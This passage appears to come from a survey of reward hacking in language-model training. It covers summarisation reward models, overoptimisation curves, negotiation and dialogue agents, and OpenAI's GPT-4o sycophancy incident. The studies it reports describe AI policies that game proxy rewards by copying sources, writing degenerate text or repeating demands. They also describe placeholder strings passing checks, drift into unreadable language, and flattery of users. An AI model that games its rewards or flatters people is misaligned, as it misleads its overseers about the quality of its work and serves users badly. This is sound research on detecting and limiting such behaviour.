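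Summaries need a length limit, because a copy of the entire source is perfectly faithful and covers everything. Within that limit, the reward must distinguish important facts from trivial ones. A reward that counts supported claims scores a summary with six trivial facts above one with the five facts a reader needs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward used to score long answers had this weakness, because it rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

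*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which also studied long answers, measured the effect of rewarding detail too heavily. Training for factual precision and relevance raised precision by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The new answers won 54.4% of comparisons with the original model's. When the reward also gave a large weight to detail, supported claims rose by 88% and precision by 22 points over the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

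## Summaries rewarded by a model of human preference

An entailment classifier measures only one part of what makes a summary good. A reward model trained on people's choices between whole summaries is meant to capture all of it. In OpenAI's early experiments, this approach produced some summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. It also produced policies that mostly copied from the source text, and policies that wrote near-gibberish when training pushed the reward too high.

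### Turning choices into a reward

Suppose that an annotator reads a text $x$ and two summaries of it, and chooses $y^+$ over $y^-$. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model $r$ on such choices by minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)\right]$$

If the reward model scores the two summaries 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts that an annotator will choose the first with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second. Adding the same number to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the annotators' choices determine only the differences between scores for summaries of the same text. Stiennon and colleagues set the arbitrary zero point so that human-written summaries averaged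 0.

If annotators usually choose the longer of two summaries, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer summaries higher scores, even if the annotators chose them for their content.

### Policies that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and CNN and Daily Mail articles. Annotators chose the best of four summaries, and the main models used 60,000 such choices. With four options, the loss becomes

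$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

where $y_b$ is the chosen summary. (The paper omits the minus sign.) With two options, this is the same as the pairwise loss.

The researchers then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy on 2 million sampled summaries. Annotators judged new summaries from the policy as training went on, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. They told annotators to penalise information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying.

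The next table shows what share of each model's sentences came word for word from the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers themselves judged faithful to it.

| Training | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Human preferences | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
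| Supervised, then human preferences | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |

The paraphrasing models often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. GPT-2 already copied sentences occasionally, and because the copies were free of such errors, the annotators' choices reinforced copying. Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gap between 8 and 26 is too large to be chance.

The policy copied selectively. Its summary began with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". This is weak evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise useful content, because untrained GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

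Accuracy does not explain all of the annotators' choices. They preferred the copying model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed with the annotators and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

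Ziegler and colleagues concluded that many annotators had favoured copied summaries because copying is much quicker to check than quality. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers did not catch this during training, partly because new judgements had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time for quality control. In a later comparison of choices among four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time. A researcher and an annotator agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

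The reward model had therefore predicted the annotators' choices well, but those choices were a poor proxy for quality. Asking the same annotators to evaluate the finished policy could not reveal the problem, and Ziegler and colleagues called such an evaluation "perilous". This is a mixed case of reward hacking because accuracy improved greatly, and the evidence that the summaries were otherwise worse than human-written ones is the researchers' own reading, for which they gave no ratings.

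### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy tone. They told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the policy still wrote natural language. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

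This was a bug rather than reward hacking, because the reward model did not overrate bad text. It gave explicit text a very low score, as the annotators intended, but a sign error made the program train the policy to seek low scores. Correcting the sign solves this problem completely, though it would not fix a reward model that overrates copying.

Reward hacking did occur in a separate test, where the reward came instead from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored this text as positive even though it doesn't form a sentence.

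### Training harder against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, put much more effort into collecting human judgements. They hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their choices. Annotators now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The task was to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens.

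Annotators preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure was about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, or 65% after correcting for summary length. The larger policy also copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size. Better judgements may have prevented the copying, but the policy also started from a supervised summariser, and starting that way had been enough to keep copying low in the 2019 experiments. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the gains with openly available models.

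Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise the reward. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, reducing the KL penalty weight $\beta$ to let the reward rise further. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first, but as the reward rose further, annotators liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

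OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that summary quality rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. Quality peaked when the summaries' reward scores reached about the 99th percentile of scores for human-written ones. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation.

The most heavily trained policy wrote summaries like these:

| Subject of the post | Beginning of the summary |
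|---|---|
| A man of 28 wants to take up gymnastics | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" |
| A landlord has not repaired a fridge | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |

The gymnastics summary ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls", and several others end "pls halp". Unlike BLEURT's hotel review, these summaries still depend on the source enough that a reader can roughly tell what each post was about. The policy had learned a style that the reward model scored too highly, and it used that style for every post.

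The KL divergence between this policy and the starting model was 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies that performed well. For a summary of 48 tokens, this means the policy made each token about 180 times as probable, on average, as the starting model did. The reward model's training data included no summaries from a policy that had moved this far from its starting model. About 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy's KL divergence from its own starting model was only 1.8.

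Tests of the later reward models suggest where parts of the style came from. The larger reward model was biased towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% or 66% of the time (the paper reports both figures), whereas other people preferred it 76% of the time. Another test used posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a human-written summary raised the smaller reward model's score about two times in three. A policy that ends its summaries with "pls halp" may be exploiting this bias towards requests for advice, though Stiennon and colleagues did not test this directly.

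The reward models were nevertheless much better proxies than ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, whereas ROUGE-1 can give both versions the same score. The researchers also compared the reward models with ROUGE as targets for best-of-n sampling, using up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when ROUGE was the target.

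### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring overoptimisation precisely requires many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Their task was following written instructions of many kinds, not summarisation. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from about 90,000 of its choices. The researchers then raised the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

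They measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so the best of 148 samples has a divergence of about 4. The average gold score, set to 0 for the starting model, fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

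In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ (which is not the KL penalty weight) determines how strongly overoptimisation erodes them. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (The value $\alpha/2\beta$ is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and has height $\beta d$.

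The table shows values of both formulas for invented constants: $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning.

| Method | $d$ | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Best of 148 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) |
| Best of 22,000 | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Best of 24 million | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 9 | 0.86 |
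| Reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 55 | 1.11 (peak) |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 | 144 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 403 | 0 |

In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, which was somewhat higher. The same KL divergence therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of optimisation, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither score.

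A larger proxy reward model delayed the fall in the gold score. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could treat $\alpha$ as constant across proxy sizes, while $\beta$ decreased as the proxy grew. If $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.12 in the example above, the peak would rise from 1.11 to 1.88 and move from a KL of 55 to 245. More training data for the proxy also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

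Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. But they acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning probably does not hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

The curves are averages, and single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n sampling with a small proxy chose these answers:

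| $n$ | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The method found the correct answer, a sponge, with ten samples, but replaced it with a tornado when given a hundred. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so it also has faults.

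Those faults limit what the experiment can show. It measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. If Ziegler and colleagues' annotators had been the gold standard, copying would have counted as a complete success. Gao and colleagues name this second gap as the main limitation of their work. They add that the results might not carry over to human judgements, because one reward model's errors tend to resemble another's.

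### Later tests of the curves

The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the outputs of such policies and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

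The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and selection among finished outputs. Lambert also treats it as a general problem, because even a very well-trained reward model's scores are at best correlated with how useful a chat model is.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If a policy's divergence from the starting model is at most $K$, its expected gain in true reward $\Delta$ satisfies, for every $t > 0$,

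$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, which gives $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$. The limit is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, in line with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The data impose a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different answers, and only a fraction $p$ of them may be relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that knew the true rewards of all these answers could do no better than pick the best one. Combining the two limits gives

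$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM = 1{,}000$), the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain cannot exceed $3.9s$, however far the policy moves. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only 38%. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a real reward model can generalise from one answer to similar ones.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy with noise-free choices, this relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The returns from more data clearly diminish, but the advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ was statistically significant only for the larger proxies.

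The rule describes the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, which a developer working from real human choices does not have. They simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model, rather than training any policies with it. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

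## Dialogue agents rewarded for completing a task

A program can check the result of some conversations, such as an agreed price or a train booking. Developers can reward a dialogue agent for that result without asking anyone to judge its messages. This avoids the errors of a reward model, but the reward then doesn't depend directly on how the messages are worded.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

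In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and exchange messages to agree on how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. The values overlap enough that the players can never both get all 10. After ten turns, a player may end the game without a deal. Both players score zero if this happens or if they report different divisions at the end.

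The supervised model learned from 5,808 conversations between crowdworkers. Given one player's items and values, it predicted the messages of both players and then the final division. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

For reinforcement learning, one copy of this model negotiated with another copy whose parameters stayed fixed. After each conversation, REINFORCE updated the first copy. In a conversation of $T$ tokens, the weight on its token at position $t$ was

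$$\gamma^{T-t}\,(r - \mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

where $r$ is its score and $\mu$, the baseline, is the running average of earlier scores. If the agent scores 8 and the average is 5, a token at the very end gets a weight of 3, and one 20 tokens earlier gets 1.1.

Lewis and colleagues also tried a method they called rollouts, which required no further training. Before each message, a program generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. The table shows average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero except in columns labelled otherwise.

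| Method | Score against supervised model | Score against people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the simulated partner by 1.7 points, but the score against people fell by 0.4. The trained model got slightly more from each deal but made fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that pursuing the goal worked better than imitating people is true of completed deals, but over all conversations, only the supervised model with rollouts outscored the plain supervised model against people. The paper gives no margin of error, so the fall of 0.4 points may be due to chance.

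The conversations suggest that the deal rate was lower because the models trained or selected for points often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked well against the simulated partner, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The model that combined both methods also tended to start messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the crowdworkers' conversations, these phrases usually came just before the end, so training may have linked them with acceptance.

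This looks like a mild case of reward hacking. The proxy reward is the score against a simulated partner, while the true aim is to negotiate well with people. The model exploited the partner's tendency to give in, much as other policies exploited errors in BLEURT.

### Why the agents' English drifted

In those experiments, only one of the two agents learned. When Lewis and colleagues updated both, the agents' messages moved away from human language.

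The points could not prevent this, because they depend only on the final division. If both agents swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball" in what they write and read, every negotiation would end with the same division and scores. The same holds for any other code that both agents use consistently. REINFORCE also reinforces odd phrases that happen to occur in successful conversations, and the other agent can adapt to those phrases if it is also learning.

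Fixing one agent removes this freedom. The fixed partner learned from human conversations, so an agent that swaps "hat" and "ball" will be misunderstood and will probably lose points. But the partner only discourages wording that gets the agent a worse deal, so the agent can still irritate people, for example by repeating the same demand a fourth time.

As a second safeguard, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement updates. They measured the remaining drift by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts human-written messages. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning raised it only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues noted that part of this rise may reflect tougher bargaining rather than worse English. Facebook's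 announcement added that most people did not realise they were talking to a bot. The reported results come from using both safeguards, so they do not show how much each contributed.

### The story of the bots that Facebook "shut down"

The drift takes up a sentence or two of the paper, but it made the experiment famous. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) printed a sample in which one bot wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other replied "balls have zero to me to me", repeating the last two words over and over. In July 2017, headlines began to present this as an emergency. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) quotes the Telegraph's headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language".

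Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and the project had not been shut down. The researchers did stop the experiments in which the bots misused English, because they wanted bots that could talk to people, and then changed the training. The paper had already described those changes in June, before the alarming headlines appeared. Dhruv Batra, another researcher on the project, compared the decision to ending any other job on a computer, according to Business Standard.

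It is harder to tell whether the bots had a language. Batra suggested that repetition could stand for a number, so writing "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. Kahn translates one garbled message as a request for three items. But the paper contains no test of these readings. One could check them by changing the number of repetitions and seeing whether the other bot's decision changed. Without such a test, the repeated words could be a useful shorthand or a meaningless pattern that training had reinforced.

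### Rewarding words or a hidden plan

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, looked for a way to reward the outcome without disturbing the language. They split the model in two. One part reads the conversation so far, $c$, and chooses a plan $z$. The other turns the plan into a message $x$:

$$p_\theta(x \mid c) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid c)\; p_\theta(x \mid z)$$

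In the best versions, a plan is a list of ten numbers from 1 to 20, which allows about ten trillion plans. The researchers did not define what the numbers mean. Both parts learned to use them during supervised training on human conversations. Reinforcement learning then updated only the part that chooses the plan:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

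Here $t$ counts turns, not tokens, and $R_t$ is the reward from turn $t$ onwards, minus a baseline. A 20-word message therefore involves one rewarded choice instead of 20. The reward can change what the model plans to communicate, but not how the model words a given plan.

In Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game, Zhao and colleagues compared this model with one that received rewards for its words and had one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates. The last column shows how many different messages each model used across all test games.

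| Model | Score against simulated partner | Perplexity | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 5.23 | 109 |
| Words, after | 7.61 | 8.23 | 5 |
| Plan, before | 2.65 | 5.35 | 58 |
| Plan, after | 7.27 | 6.14 | 202 |

The word-level model scored slightly higher with only five messages. It had learned that the simulated partner would eventually accept a repeated demand. In one game, the hat was worth 6 points to the partner, which wrote that it had to have the hat. The model sent the same request for the hat and ball three times, and the partner agreed. The model scored all 10 of its possible points.

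Those messages are good English, even though the model's perplexity had risen by more than half. A model that always makes the same grammatical demand is bad at predicting what people write. Readers would object to the repetition, and counting the different messages measures that more directly than perplexity does.

The wording itself deteriorated in a second task, based on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people ask for help with things like train bookings. The model wrote the system's replies, a program checked whether they gave all the information the user had requested, and the success rate was the reward.

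| Model | Success | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 60.96% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Words, after | 79.07% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Plan, before | 57.36% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Plan, after | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The two trained models had almost the same success rate, but the word-level model had stopped writing sentences. The replies contain placeholders that a program later fills in. With the placeholders in capitals, one reply read "TRAIN is leaving PLACE on DAY on DAY on TRAIN TRAIN NUMBER TRAIN leaving". The checking program looked for the required items, so a string of placeholders was enough to pass. The set-up made this easier because each reply was followed by the next turn of the original human conversation, with no simulated user to express confusion.

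When Zhao and colleagues added one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement updates, the word-level model wrote proper sentences again, but its success rate did not rise as far. The plan-level model avoided most of this trade-off, although its BLEU score still fell by a third. The researchers collected no human ratings of either model. They also tested plans made of continuous values, which often made training unstable. They suspected that reinforcement learning had produced plans unlike any in the supervised training, which the second part of the model could not put into words.

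Developers still separate strategy from wording. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules calculate every price and a language model, if one is used, only writes the messages. This prevents training from distorting the language to get a better price, but it also limits the system to the strategies its designers included.

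### Task rewards for large models

Other developers have returned to rewarding a whole model for the outcome. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to haggle over products listed on Amazon. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on price $P$, the reward is

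$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

The seller was another copy of the same model and could have made mistakes that the buyer could exploit. A program therefore intercepted any message in which the seller's price went below its cost. This prevents sales at a loss but would not stop a buyer from winning concessions by repeating its demands.

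At first the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Between training rounds 12 and 20, this caused many negotiations to fail, as had happened when Lewis and colleagues' models bargained with people. Because the buyer's failures occurred during training, it could learn from them. It began to make concessions and argue for its offers, and its reward rose again. The trained buyer got better prices than models more than ten times its size, including against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

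The reward still does not measure what the buyer writes during the negotiation. A false claim that another shop charges less would earn as much as a true one if both lowered the price by the same amount. The five measures that Liu and colleagues tracked during training cover prices, deals and budgets, but not honesty or wording.

Agents also still overfit to simulated partners. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports "user simulator hacking" in agents trained with a language model that plays the user. When the simulated user's wording varied little, the agent's reward rose faster and higher during training. But when a different model played the user, an agent trained with more varied wording performed better. As in the bargaining game, the higher training reward came partly from familiarity with one partner.

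Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a general account of why such rewards leave language unprotected. They study models that write out their reasoning $z$ before an answer $y$ and receive a reward only for a correct answer. The probability of that answer is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

A model can therefore replace readable reasoning with unreadable reasoning without losing reward, as long as it reaches the same answers. In Lewis and colleagues' game, the conversation corresponds to $z$ and the division of items to $y$. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training puts an upper limit on drift, measured as the model's KL divergence from human language, but that rewarding correct answers does not.

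Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the highest possible reward requires complete certainty about the best answer, which counts as infinite drift by their measure even if the reasoning is in perfect English. They acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers, and that the theorem does not establish how much drift a useful level of reward requires.

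### Rewards for a good conversation

Casual chat has no deal or booking to check. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for signs of success in the conversation itself. Their reward was a weighted sum of seven signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The bot asks a question | 0.157 |
| The user laughs ("ha") | 0.153 |
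| The user writes more words | 0.148 |
| The user's message is positive | 0.142 |
| The user's mood improves during the conversation | 0.142 |
| The bot's reply is close in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
| The conversation lasts longer | 0.120 |

The bots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. They used Q-learning instead of REINFORCE. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each possible next word. If it overestimated the reward for a word that the earlier bots had seldom used in a given context, the recordings contained too few examples to correct the error.

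The question signal was the easiest to exploit because it did not depend on the user. A bot got half of the signal for using a question word and the other half for using a question mark. A bot trained only to maximise the reward asked a question every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?"

A KL penalty kept the language more realistic. Bots trained with it became polite and cheerful, presumably because such messages had drawn positive replies in the recordings. People who chatted with the bots rated them on seven-point scales. The version without the penalty scored 1.87 for quality and 2.36 for fluency, compared with 2.38 and 3.24 for the same method with the penalty. Even a bot rewarded only for asking questions scored 2.29 and 4.31 when trained with the penalty, so this crude reward did much less harm when the penalty kept the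 bot close to ordinary language.

Ratings were still generally low. The bots trained with a KL penalty drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues concluded that the signals did not fully capture what makes a conversation good. The most successful single signal was positive sentiment in the user's messages.

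The reward can also come from a language model that judges whether a reply seems natural, but policies exploit this kind of reward too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to reply as a person learned to score well with a small judge model by writing very long messages, asking needless questions and repeating earlier turns word for word. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits, but others appeared. The habits were less effective with a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested several rewards for naturalness on models that play the user, and some of these rewards made the conversations less natural than training without one.

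## Chat assistants rewarded for approval and personality

Developers train commercial chat assistants on many rewards at once and seldom publish details when one of those rewards causes unwanted behaviour. OpenAI has published such details twice. In 2025 it explained why GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, began flattering users after an update, and in 2026 it explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. Both explanations rely on internal data, little of which OpenAI has published.

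### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

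The company's first explanation, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The longer post of 2 May was more specific. OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of rewards:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The individual rewards $r_k$ include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

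Several additions to a reward can together make training favour flattery, even if none would do so alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and three additions each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer leads by 0.18 with one addition and by 0.06 with two, but trails by 0.06 with all three. However, OpenAI named only one new reward, and the other changes may have worked differently.

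OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights, the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, or the results of training without the new reward. The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but without this information nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had shown no problem, and people seemed to like the new model in an A/B test that gave it to a small share of users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

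The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model, which partly repeated the measurement the model had trained on. Translation researchers had the same problem when they used COMET to evaluate systems trained on COMET. The expert testers' judgement was more independent. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a release, to test for sycophancy before deployment and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

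### Approval as a measure of quality

A reward based on users' ratings can go wrong even if it predicts those ratings perfectly, because people may approve of answers that serve them badly. The A/B test suggests that this happened with GPT-4o. Studies of preference data have found more mixed evidence on how much people like being agreed with.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, defined sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They examined 15,000 choices from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two answers from an assistant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

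$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices, but no feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, a single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% at most. Truthfulness also helped.

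Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates, so these figures show what a policy could exploit. Agreeing answers that weren't selected this way would probably win less often.

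Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to whether the user liked a text, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat such mistakes. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward cannot have been the only cause.

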